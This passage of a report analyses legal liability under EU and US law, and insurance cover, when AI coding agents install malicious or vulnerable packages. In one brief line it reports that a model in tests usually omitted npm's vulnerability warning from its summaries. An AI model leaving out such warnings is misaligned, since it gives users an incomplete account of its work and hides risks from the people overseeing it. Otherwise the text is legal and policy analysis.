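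If an owner lacks the powers the role requires, the company should either grant them or give the responsibility to someone who already has them. Otherwise, naming an owner mainly decides in advance who will be blamed.

### Whether cyber insurance pays

A typical cyber policy covers investigation, data recovery, some lost income and claims from people whose data leaked. To an insurer, a malicious package that steals credentials is ordinary malware, so the policy will probably cover the incident whether a person or an agent ran the install. Cyber policies generally don't cover replacing a vulnerable package that nobody has exploited, because that is maintenance.

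If the company in the example has a cyber policy that pays up to $1 million above a $50,000 excess, it still bears $1 million of its $2 million loss even if the insurer accepts the whole claim. Cover for lost income often starts only after a waiting period of several hours, and many policies exclude some attacks by foreign states. Many also exclude liability that exists only because the company agreed to it in a contract. An indemnity to an agent vendor could fall under that exclusion, so the finance director should show the vendor's terms to the insurance broker before signing either contract. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related losses from other business policies, so the broker should confirm in writing that the cyber policy has no such exclusion.

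A company can also lose its insurance cover by giving inaccurate answers on the application form. In 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a US court to void the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had misdescribed its use of multi-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to void the policy. A company takes a similar risk if it tells its insurer that a person approves every software installation but its agents start in automatic mode. Whoever fills in the form should get this answer from the person who controls the agents' settings, and ask the broker whether the insurer needs to know when a default changes.

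## Who is liable under European Union law

Two European Union laws create duties that a seller's disclaimer cannot remove, so contracts don't fully determine who pays. The Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), requires software and connected devices sold in the EU to be secure, and authorities can fine companies that break it. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products. Even a careful company that complies with the Act can owe compensation under the Directive.

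The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027. The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. Neither law has a specific rule for packages that an AI agent chose, so some conclusions about who is liable for them are inferences.

The European Commission adopted guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The March 2026 draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), contains detailed examples about open-source packages. The Commission revised the draft after a public consultation, so companies should check these examples against the adopted version, C(2026) 5252, before relying on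 them.

### Who counts as a manufacturer

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which include apps and other programs that connect to a device or network. The manufacturer is whoever markets such a product under its own name or trademark in the course of business. It has to handle vulnerabilities in the whole product, including packages other people wrote. If an agent adds a package to a company's app, the company has the same duties as if an employee had added it. The agent can't take over those duties because it isn't a legal person.

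The Act doesn't apply to software that a company builds only for its own staff, because the company doesn't supply it to anyone. It usually doesn't apply to services that customers reach through a browser either. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary of the adopted guidance, explains that users must normally download, install or otherwise receive the software for the Act to apply. A lot of code written by agents therefore falls outside the Act. Larger cloud providers have security duties under a separate law, the NIS 2 Directive.

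According to *Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide by the Italian software company noze, a company that breaks the Act's essential security requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €600 million.

### Due diligence when an agent chose the package

Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence so that third-party components don't compromise the product's security. As OSADL's *Who is responsible for CRA compliance of third-party or Open Source components* (2025) explains, this includes open-source components. The Act's introductory recitals list four suitable actions, of which a manufacturer should consider one or more, depending on the risk:

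- checking whether the component's manufacturer has shown that it complies with the Act, for example through the CE mark
- checking that the component gets regular security updates
- looking it up in public vulnerability databases
- running further security tests

Few npm or PyPI packages are likely to have a CE mark, since most come from people who don't have to comply with the Act. For most packages an agent installs, only the other three actions will be useful.

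Article 13(5) doesn't require a person to do this work, so an automatic lookup before the install should count. But a company probably can't excuse a missing check by saying that an agent made the choice, or that its agents install too many packages to check. In the March draft, the Commission considers a manufacturer's costs and willingness to take risks irrelevant to whether its product meets the requirements.

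Under the draft, manufacturers should also work out what the product needs from a component and verify that the component provides it. For the payment webhook, the test with a valid and an altered signature is good evidence of this, but an agent's statement that the package is widely used is not, even if it is true.

From December 2027, products must also be free of known exploitable vulnerabilities when manufacturers place them on the market, subject to the manufacturers' assessment of the risks. Under the draft, a vulnerability is known once a prominent public database lists it. A company therefore couldn't claim ignorance on the grounds that its agent had left npm's warning out of a summary, as GPT-5.5 usually did in Bagmar and Saraf's tests. The company could still argue that attackers can't exploit the flaw in its product. That argument might succeed for the vulnerable cryptography version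 in the failing webhook record, but only if somebody had noticed and assessed the flaw before the release.

Hijacked releases are harder to classify. In its first hours, a malicious release of a popular package could pass two of the recitals' checks, because the package has a good update history and the release is not yet in any vulnerability database. A functional test might not reveal the malware either. Article 13(5) is best read as a duty to take proper care rather than a guarantee, so a company that had also checked provenance and used a cooldown (a delay before installing new releases) would have a strong defence. The recitals mention neither measure, but an authority could still argue that the risk called for a cooldown, especially now that Dependabot and pnpm apply one by default.

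The Act protects the product's users more than the developer's machine. A company could plausibly meet its duty of due diligence by checking every dependency thoroughly before release, even if it let its agents install anything. An install script could steal the developer's credentials before that check.

### Reporting flaws and listing components

Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. According to the Commission's draft, the duty covers only the version in the product and only flaws in the component itself. It doesn't apply if the component has no maintainer, or if the manufacturer keeps its own separate copy and no longer relies on the original project. The maintainer doesn't have to accept the fix.

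If an agent patches a security hole in a local copy of a package so that the tests pass, the company may owe the maintainer both a report and the patch without anyone noticing. The harness should therefore flag edits to third-party code. If an attacker registered the package under an invented name, the maintainer is the attacker, so it is more useful to report the package to the registry.

Manufacturers will also need a software bill of materials in a common machine-readable format. It must list at least the product's top-level dependencies, as Huehn notes in *CRA for Manufacturers*. A list with only those dependencies would be inadequate for tracing an attack like the one on LiteLLM, because it would miss a malicious release that came in through another package.

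Incident reporting is the part of the Act already in force. A manufacturer must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to a national computer security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that this duty covers products that were already on the market.

| Deadline | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
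|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the 72-hour notification |

The manufacturer must also tell affected users. An incident counts as severe if, among other things, it could lead to malicious code in the product. If a package steals the credentials that a company uses to publish its app, the company probably has to report the theft even if the app still contains no malicious code.

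It isn't settled when a company "becomes aware" of something that only its agent has seen. According to Orrick, the adopted guidance takes its interpretation from EU data protection guidelines, which require reasonable certainty that an incident has occurred. An agent's unread log entry may not meet that standard, but a company that ignores its agents' security warnings is unlikely to be treated leniently. The safest course is to send those warnings to a person who can start the 24-hour process.

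### Maintainers, stewards and registries

One example in the Commission's draft closely matches the usual case. A developer publishes a free library on a public package repository with a donation link, and a manufacturer puts the library in its product. Neither the developer nor the repository has obligations under the Act, but the manufacturer must exercise due diligence.

A maintainer can lose this exemption by making money from the software, for example by charging for it or by giving security updates only to people who donate, which the draft treats as charging a price. Selling optional training or consultancy for a free tool doesn't end the exemption. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, reports that the adopted guidance also leaves ordinary voluntary donations outside the Act.

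The Act creates a category between volunteers and manufacturers, called open-source software stewards. A steward is an organisation, not an individual, that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2026) considers the definition broad enough to include the Linux, Apache and Eclipse foundations. A company that sells one edition of a program and gives away another is the manufacturer of the paid edition and, under the guidance, the steward of the free one.

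Stewards must have a documented cybersecurity policy, handle vulnerabilities and cooperate with authorities, but they can't be fined. Their reporting duties depend on what they do for the project. Under the draft, a steward that supplies engineers must report exploited vulnerabilities it learns of, and one that runs the project's servers must report severe incidents affecting them. A foundation that only manages the branding and collects donations has neither duty.

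Registries have even fewer duties. According to the Act's recitals, merely hosting software, including through package managers, doesn't place it on the market. Hosting can be one sign that an organisation is a steward, but the draft requires sustained support for the specific project. The Python Software Foundation is probably the steward of Python, which it helps to develop, but not of the hundreds of thousands of packages that other people have uploaded to PyPI.

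npm is a slightly harder case because a company runs it and sells paid plans for private packages. Someone could argue that the npm program is a commercial product and that the registry is part of it, since the program can't download public packages without one. The recital on package managers points the other way, and it seems unlikely that an authority would make GitHub answer for every public package on that basis.

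Registries probably count as hosting services under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act generally protects hosts from liability for what users upload, as long as they act promptly once they know that something is illegal. Registries therefore have a reason to respond quickly to malware reports, but no general duty to inspect packages before publishing them.

### Downloaded and hosted agents

A coding agent that users install on their own machines is a product under the Act, and its vendor is the manufacturer. This should include Claude Code and the local version of Codex. An agent that runs in the vendor's cloud and is used only through a browser is generally outside the Act, although it may do the same work.

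Most downloaded agents also depend on a model in the cloud. The Act treats remote processing as part of the product if the manufacturer developed the software, or had it developed, and the product needs the processing to perform one of its functions. Anthropic's hosted model would therefore probably be part of Claude Code. GitHub's Copilot CLI can use the same model, but GitHub didn't develop it. Under the Commission's draft, GitHub would have to treat the model like a third-party component, assess the risks and exercise similar due diligence.

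The rule could produce odd results for cloud agents. If a vendor also supplies a desktop program that starts tasks in its cloud, the cloud agent may count as part of that program. The same agent would then be covered for people who use it through the desktop program but not through the website.

From December 2027, vendors will have to supply covered agents with secure default settings. It is unsettled whether automatic approval of installs meets that standard. Anthropic could argue that its classifier protects users better than manual approval by tired people, while an authority could ask why the harness didn't look up known vulnerabilities first. The vendor couldn't answer simply by telling customers to review everything because, according to the draft, instructions to users can't make up for shortcomings in the product's design.

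### What the Product Liability Directive changes

The Directive replaces a 1985 law. Under both, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. The new Directive makes clear that software is a product, whether people install it or use it in the cloud. A hosted coding agent can therefore be a product under the Directive even if the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover it. The AI Act matters here mainly because the Directive uses that Act's definition of AI providers and treats those providers as manufacturers.

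A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer of the finished product is liable for defects in components that it integrated. The component's manufacturer can also be liable. If both are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either company, and the company that pays can try to recover some of the money from the other.

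This shared liability usually doesn't arise when the component is free open-source software, because the Directive doesn't apply to software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If a company puts a volunteer's defective package in its app, the company is liable and the volunteer isn't. An open repository that supplies the package normally isn't liable either, unless it does so commercially.

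An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, but the victim's own carelessness can, for example if they failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage. Contracts can't exclude or cap this liability to the victim, so the disclaimers common in software terms don't affect these claims.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. It is not enough that the manufacturer itself had no reasonable chance of discovering it. This defence, which some countries may restrict, would probably fail for a hijacked release like LiteLLM's, because comparing the release with the public source code would have revealed the defect.

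The Directive excludes "the mere source code of software", which it treats as information. It is unclear whether this exclusion covers npm packages, since they often consist of JavaScript source code that runs without being converted into another form. An app company would have trouble relying on the exclusion, because its customers receive a working app. A business that sells only source code has a better argument. An agent vendor might too if its product only suggested text, but an agent that runs an install command does more than that.

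### Which victims and losses count

Only natural persons, not companies, can claim compensation under the Directive. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used the property only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim didn't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or privacy violations by themselves.

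This excludes most of what malicious packages have done in the attacks described so far, because they usually steal credentials. The Directive's recitals distinguish a leak of data from its destruction, so a package that deletes a customer's photos fits the Directive much better than one that copies their password. People whose personal data leaked may have a claim under the EU's data protection law instead.

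The Directive doesn't cover a company's commercial losses. In the earlier example of a $4.4 million loss, the company couldn't use the Directive to recover any of its $2 million share. If its customers were businesses, they couldn't use it to recover their losses either. They would need a claim in contract or under national negligence law.

Self-employed developers are partly protected. Suppose an agent installs a package that wipes a freelancer's laptop, which held family photos and a client's project. If the agent was defective, its vendor could owe the freelancer the cost of recovering the photos, but not the project. To determine whether it was defective, a court would have to decide whether the public is entitled to expect an agent to stop such an install. The vendor's warnings wouldn't be enough to make an otherwise defective agent safe.

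Approval fatigue could help the freelancer. Courts assessing a product must consider foreseeable misuse, and the recitals give the example of someone operating machinery without concentrating. Clicking "yes" to the sixteenth install prompt of the day is similar. The vendor could reply that the freelancer was at fault and ask the court to reduce its liability.

### Proving a claim

Victims normally have to prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other, but the Directive makes this easier. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. For a bad package, this could include the decision record, the agent's session log and the scan results. The company may have to compile these records in a form the court can understand.

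Courts must presume that a product was defective in several situations:

- The company doesn't disclose the evidence it was ordered to.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

A court must also presume a defect or the causal link if the victim shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The victim doesn't have to explain how an AI model works to benefit from this rule. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

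The second situation connects the two laws. A company that ships an app with a known exploitable vulnerability may break the Cyber Resilience Act, and an injured customer could then use that breach to establish a defect. This reading seems sound for breaches of the Act's security requirements. A failure of due diligence is less certain to count by itself, because that duty concerns the company's conduct rather than the product's safety.

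A company that keeps no decision records would have little to offer if the victim relied on technical complexity, and it would find it harder to identify another company that should share the cost. It might still think that keeping none is safer, because it can't disclose a record that never existed, so a missing record wouldn't automatically create a presumption. Claims generally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, so records for consumer products should be kept for at least that long.

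### How far countries have got

The Directive works through national laws, which member states have to pass by 9 December 2026. If a country misses the deadline, a customer there might have to rely on older rules that are less clear about software, because a person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the national measures that each country has notified, so a company can check the countries where it sells.

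The Cyber Resilience Act's duties on due diligence and component lists don't apply until December 2027. The maker of a consumer app that first goes on sale in January 2027 can be liable under the Directive, but until December its only duty under the Act will be to report incidents.

### A consumer app under both laws

Suppose a company starts selling a photo-storage app to European consumers in March 2028, when both laws fully apply. A few months later, a coding agent it has downloaded adds an image-conversion package that a volunteer publishes on npm. An attacker has just hijacked the volunteer's account and published a malicious release, which the agent installs an hour later. The company ships it in an update that afternoon. The package deletes some customers' photos and copies their saved passwords.

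| Party | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| App company | Manufacturer, with duties of due diligence and reporting | Liable for covered damage if the app was defective | Clear from the text, and the finding of a defect is a strong inference |
| Volunteer | No duties | Not liable | Clear from the text |
| npm | No duties for hosting the package | Probably not liable | Inference, because a company runs the registry |
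| Agent vendor | Manufacturer of the agent, but not of the app | Possibly liable if the agent was defective | The first part follows from the guidance, the second is an untested inference |

If the vendor had supplied only a browser-based agent, it would probably have had no duties under the Act, but its position under the Directive would have been the same.

The app company can't avoid liability by arguing that the malware arrived after the app went on sale, because the company controlled the update. The fact that the agent chose the package doesn't help the company either. Under the Act, an authority would probably ask why the company had no cooldown and whether it had checked the release in any other way. Even a company that had taken every reasonable precaution would probably still be liable to its customers, because an app that deletes people's photos is clearly defective.

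The amount it owes depends on what each victim lost:

| Loss | Recoverable under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| €400 that a customer pays to recover family photos | Yes |
| €2,000 taken from a customer's bank account with a stolen password | Probably not, because it is a purely financial loss |
| €15,000 of client work that a wedding photographer had stored in the app | No, because the photographer used the data for work |
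| €200,000 that the app company spends on its own clean-up | No, because the claimant is a company |

A customer who had a free backup of the photos might have no loss to claim. The bank customer may have other rights, for example against the bank or under data protection law.

The customers could also try suing the agent vendor. The Directive protects anyone harmed by a defective product, not only the person who bought it. But the agent isn't a component of the app, so the customers would have to prove that the agent was defective and that this defect caused their photos to be deleted. Most would find it much easier to sue the app company.

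The app company could then seek a contribution from the vendor if the vendor was liable for the same damage. The Directive stops a vendor from using a liability cap in its contract against an injured customer, but it doesn't expressly prevent the vendor from using the cap against another business. If national law upheld the cap, the app company might have to pay every covered claim in full and recover no more than a year's subscription fees from the vendor.

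## Who is liable under United States law

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's Product Liability Directive. Victims rely mainly on contract law and tort law (the law of wrongs outside contracts), which vary by state. Judges developed much of this law long before AI agents existed. The best-known recent cases on faulty software and AI don't involve coding agents or packages, so applying them to a bad package that an agent installed requires some inference.

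### The claims a victim could bring

A victim with a contract can sue for breach. In the earlier example of a $4.4 million loss, the company could sue its agent vendor, and the company's customers could sue the company. Each would have to identify a broken promise and would then face a liability cap. State law adds promises to sales of goods, such as that the goods suit their ordinary purpose, and courts have often applied these to software. Sellers can usually disclaim them if the disclaimer is conspicuous, which is why software terms contain paragraphs in capital letters.

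A negligence claim doesn't require a contract. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the victim must show a duty to take care, a breach of that duty, and an injury that the breach caused. A defendant breaches the duty by creating "an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm". A company that let an unattended agent install new packages on a machine holding its customers' passwords might well have created such a risk.

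Strict product liability doesn't require carelessness, but the victim has to show that the product was defective. In design cases, many states also expect the victim to show that a safer design was practical. Bagmar and Saraf's pre-install check would be useful evidence of this in a lawsuit against an agent vendor.

### Disclaimers and purely financial losses

A disclaimer binds only people who agreed to it, so an agent vendor's terms don't bind its customers' customers. Some states also refuse to enforce certain disclaimers even against people who agreed to them. In California, a contract can't excuse fraud or wilful injury, and courts are reluctant to let one excuse gross negligence (an extreme lack of care). In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that a contract can't cap damages for wilful injury either, but that businesses may still cap them for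 an ordinary breach of contract. Failing to block a bad package will rarely count as wilful, so courts will probably enforce the vendors' caps in most disputes with business customers.

Customers who never accepted the vendor's terms face a different obstacle, the economic loss rule. In most states, it stops people from using negligence or product liability to recover purely financial losses. The rule is meant to keep commercial disputes in contract law, where the parties can agree who bears the risk. That makes sense for a company and its vendor, but less for people who had no chance to negotiate with the vendor. In the example, the customers' contracts with the company left $2.4 million of their losses uncovered. If those losses were purely financial, the customers probably could not recover them from the vendor in tort. States recognise different exceptions, and courts disagree about whether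 deleted data counts as damaged property.

A pending lawsuit shows how a claimant might avoid the economic loss rule. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled some 7,000 flights and sued CrowdStrike in Georgia, putting its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike argued that the rule barred Delta's tort claims. In May 2025, a judge narrowed the case but let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. Trespass is a wrong whether or not the two sides have a contract, so a trespass claim can sometimes avoid the rule.

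The judge decided only that those claims could proceed, not that CrowdStrike was liable. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the fault if it had tested the update on a single computer. An agent vendor's customer could similarly argue that the harness would have caught a known vulnerability if it had checked a free public database. However, skipping one lookup seems less extreme than sending an untested update to millions of machines.

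### Whether software is a product

Product liability developed around physical goods, and courts have long disagreed about whether it covers software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product where her claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas its chatbots expressed. Under that distinction, an agent running an install command without checking the package looks like a matter of design, while a chat answer that only recommends a package is closer to an idea.

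The judge also let the mother argue that Google was liable as the supplier of a component. A similar argument could apply to the company that supplies an agent's model when another company makes the harness. But *Garcia* is weak authority because it was an early ruling by one trial judge. No appeal court will review it, since the parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle.

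### The attacker's crime

Almost every defendant in a malicious package case can argue that a criminal caused the harm. Courts often accept that a later crime breaks the causal link between a careless act and the damage, but usually not when the act was careless because it risked that very crime. For example, someone who leaves a shop unlocked overnight would have difficulty arguing that a burglary was unforeseeable.

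Another compromise of LiteLLM, in October 2026, would test this rule well. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces it to a master key that someone committed to a public repository in May. The exposed key led to the theft of three GitHub tokens, and on 21 October LiteLLM's own release pipeline published a malicious version to PyPI. A victim could argue that theft is foreseeable when a key is public for five months. LiteLLM could answer that its licence disclaims liability and that a long series of criminal acts came between the key's exposure and the damage. The second defence is stronger against a more remote victim, such as a customer of a company whose agent installed the release.

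This defence is weaker for an agent vendor. Its customers need pre-install checks largely because attackers publish malicious packages, so the vendor would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. It has a better argument if the attacker used a new method that no reasonable check would have caught.

### When nobody was careless

Under negligence law, some victims will have nobody to sue if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to outsiders. Hawthorne raises this problem about AI agents in general in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*. A customer harmed by a hijacked release could have nobody to sue if the release had passed a cooldown and a provenance check.

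Strict liability would help such victims. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls the choice between strict liability and negligence a core dispute, and says a court may have to divide responsibility among the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that deployed the agent and the user. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) warns that strict liability might not work. It could also discourage open-source AI and push AI companies into competing with their own customers. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for claims over foundation models, the large general-purpose models that agents use.

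Negligence suits package installs better than it suits many other AI harms. If an agent installs a misspelt package, a court needs to know whether anyone looked the name up first. The harness's log can show that, even if nobody can explain why the model requested the package. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) reports that many scholars think AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing liability rules, a concern that applies less here. The precautions are also inexpensive and well known, which makes it easier to argue that a careful company would have taken them.

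Employers have to pay for their employees' negligence even if they supervised them well. This rule doesn't transfer easily to AI agents, because the employee must have committed a tort and an agent has no legal duties to breach. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* discusses asking instead whether a person who did the same things would have broken the law. The paper favors giving agents real duties, mainly because agents may think and act too differently from people for the comparison to work. The comparison is unusually easy for installs, though, because developers type the same commands. If courts adopted this comparison, a company that ran an agent could owe damages for an install that would have been negligent if a developer had made it, even if the company had supervised the agent carefully.

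### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46, in force since January 2026. The defendant may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may present evidence that someone else was at fault.

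The table applies this to a user and an agent vendor whom the same customer has sued over a malicious package.

| Argument | Likely to come from | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent chose the package by itself" | User | No |
| "The model acts on its own, so we aren't responsible" | Vendor | No |
| "The harness could have looked the package up and didn't" | User | Yes, as evidence of the vendor's fault |
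| "The user left passwords where the agent could reach them" | Vendor | Yes, as evidence of the user's fault |
| "Nobody could have known that this release was malicious" | Either | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| "The stolen data came from a different breach" | Either | Yes, as evidence about causation |

The user and the vendor can therefore blame each other, but not the agent. In California, a victim can generally collect all of its financial losses from any defendant that is liable for them, so their dispute mostly affects which company pays in the end. Their contract may change that result.

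A vendor may try to present the forbidden argument as a permitted one by saying that nobody could have foreseen the model's choice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected foreseeability to be a problem, because a plaintiff normally has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and an autonomous system may do something its owner never wanted. Courts will have to decide how to tell the two arguments apart. For invented package names, the vendor's argument should fail on the facts. Researchers have published how often models invent names, and even lists of the names, so a vendor can foresee the mistake without predicting the particular name.

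The permitted defences seem to answer an objection from business groups. The version of the bill before the state Senate in June 2025 contained only the ban. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, feared that courts would use the ban to exclude any evidence about an AI system, even if relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The final law allows evidence on all three.

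AB 316 changes less than its wording might suggest. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the autonomy defence. The committee's main example was Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay $812.02. Plaintiffs must also still prove every part of their claim under AB 316, so they still face the economic loss rule and the dispute over whether software is a product.

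The ban on blaming an agent's autonomy covers every civil action, so it should also apply when a user sues its vendor over the user's own losses. The vendor could still rely on its liability cap. The law does not cover a volunteer who wrote a faulty package by hand, but it may cover one who used an agent to write it, if the agent caused the fault.

### Claims against a registry

Registries have stronger protection than anyone else involved, except perhaps volunteer maintainers. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The plaintiff in *Diep v. Apple* (2024) had downloaded a fake cryptocurrency wallet from Apple's App Store, and thieves used it to take her money. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred her claims over Apple's review and distribution of the app.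 A claim that npm or PyPI should have screened out a malicious package would probably fail for the same reason.

Section 230 is less likely to protect a registry from claims about its own conduct. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the same court let parents sue over the design of Snapchat's speed filter because the claim didn't depend on what users had posted. The npm trusted publishing flaw, which GitHub took almost four months to fix, could support a similar claim if a victim came forward. The victim would argue that the harm came from npm's faulty access controls, not from its decision to host a package.

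A registry's statements about safety are also its own conduct. The *Diep* court didn't apply Section 230 to claims about Apple's statements on its store's safety, although those claims failed for other reasons. The TanStack attack disproved npm's claim that nobody can extract trusted publishing's tokens, so GitHub would be wise to correct it.

Even without Section 230, a victim would have trouble suing a registry because registries give public packages away. Warranties for goods normally require a sale, and strict product liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise commercially distribute products. The Python Software Foundation is a non-profit that charges nothing for downloads, so neither rule fits it well. GitHub is a company that sells private npm plans, so a victim could argue that its free packages are part of a business. A negligence claim doesn't require a sale, but the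 victim would have to persuade a court that a free registry owes every downloader a duty of care.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* notes that she released it in March 2026 as a discussion draft. If Congress repealed Section 230, PyPI might have to spend money defending claims it would eventually win, which would be a serious burden for a registry with a small staff.

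Agent vendors can't always count on Section 230, which protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, contrasts carriers such as phone companies, which aren't liable for what their customers say, with publishers such as newspapers, which choose their words. He reports that a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries because they were the company's own statements. US law on this point is unsettled. If an agent copies a package name from a stranger's README, its vendor can argue that someone else provided the information. That argument is harder to make if the vendor's own model invented the name, or if the claim is about running the install command, which is an action rather than publishing.

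### What federal agencies can ask of suppliers

The federal government can also influence software companies as their customer. In September 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies buy things, issued memorandum M-22-18, which required agencies to obtain a statement from software producers that they followed NIST's guidance on secure development. According to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers at Covington, a second memorandum, M-23-16, applied the requirement to the producer of the finished product. A standard form for the statement followed in March 2024.

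The form covered third-party components, so a producer would have had to account for packages its agents chose. It was a self-attestation, which meant nobody had to check it before the agency used the software. But under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly lies to get paid by the government can owe three times the damage, so signing the form carelessly was risky.

OMB withdrew both memoranda on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (M-26-05), OMB director Vought (2026) says that the old policy imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He adds that the policy neglected insecure hardware and kept agencies from developing requirements to suit their own risks.

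Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and set their own security policies. They may keep using the old form, and they may write contracts that require a supplier to provide a current SBOM on request. For a cloud service, the contract should specify the SBOM of the live production system, so that the supplier can't send one for a tidier test version.

The complaint about paperwork has some merit, because a supplier could sign the form truthfully and still ship a hijacked package release an hour after it appeared. The point about hardware is weaker, since OMB could have added hardware to the policy. The withdrawal also has a drawback, because a single form gave every supplier the same reason to keep track of its packages, and suppliers may now face different demands from each agency, or none. Covington's lawyers think it is uncertain whether, or how quickly,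 agencies will develop their own processes, and they advise suppliers not to treat the change as permission to neglect security.

An agency buying software that AI agents helped to write would probably learn more from a software bill of materials (SBOM) than from the form, because an SBOM names the packages. It doesn't show who checked them, so the agency could also ask for the decision records.

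### Proposals to change the law

The Biden administration proposed a general law on software liability in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, but Congress never passed one. Software makers would have been liable for failing to take reasonable precautions, and those with market power could not have disclaimed all liability by contract. Open-source developers would not have been responsible when other companies used their components in commercial products. The strategy also proposed a safe harbour, which would have protected companies from liability if they followed specified practices, and suggested NIST's framework as a starting point.

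A safe harbour would give companies a good reason to check their packages, but its standards could soon go out of date. The current version of NIST's framework predates most package managers' cooldown settings, which delay the installation of new releases. A company could have followed the framework, installed every new release within minutes, and still qualified for protection.

Congress has since focused on AI but hasn't settled on an approach. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill from September 2025, has sections on unconscionable limits on liability and on harm to a "business or consumer", so companies could apparently sue under it, which they can't do under the EU directive. The committee says the bill would classify AI systems as products and let victims bring product liability claims under federal law. Stone, in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability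 Standards for AI Systems*, explains that businesses deploying AI could be liable for misusing or modifying it, but could ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer was available and solvent. That would help a company whose agent had installed a bad package while running with its ordinary settings. The RISE Act, also from 2025, would instead give developers conditional immunity for errors their AI products make, according to its text on Congress.wiki. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes them.

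Support for expanding AI liability grew in late 2026. In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

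The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risks, offers legislators a model bill that would void any contract between businesses that shifts a frontier developer's liability onto others. The bill would probably strike down clauses like the one in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, which made customers cover certain claims against OpenAI. The developer would count as the model's manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. An ordinary harness probably wouldn't count as such a change, since developers expect other companies to build harnesses around their models.

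### Whether the SAFE AI Act would cover a bad package

A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The bill's sponsors, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, come from both parties. They published an outline on 19 November 2026 and the draft about two weeks later.

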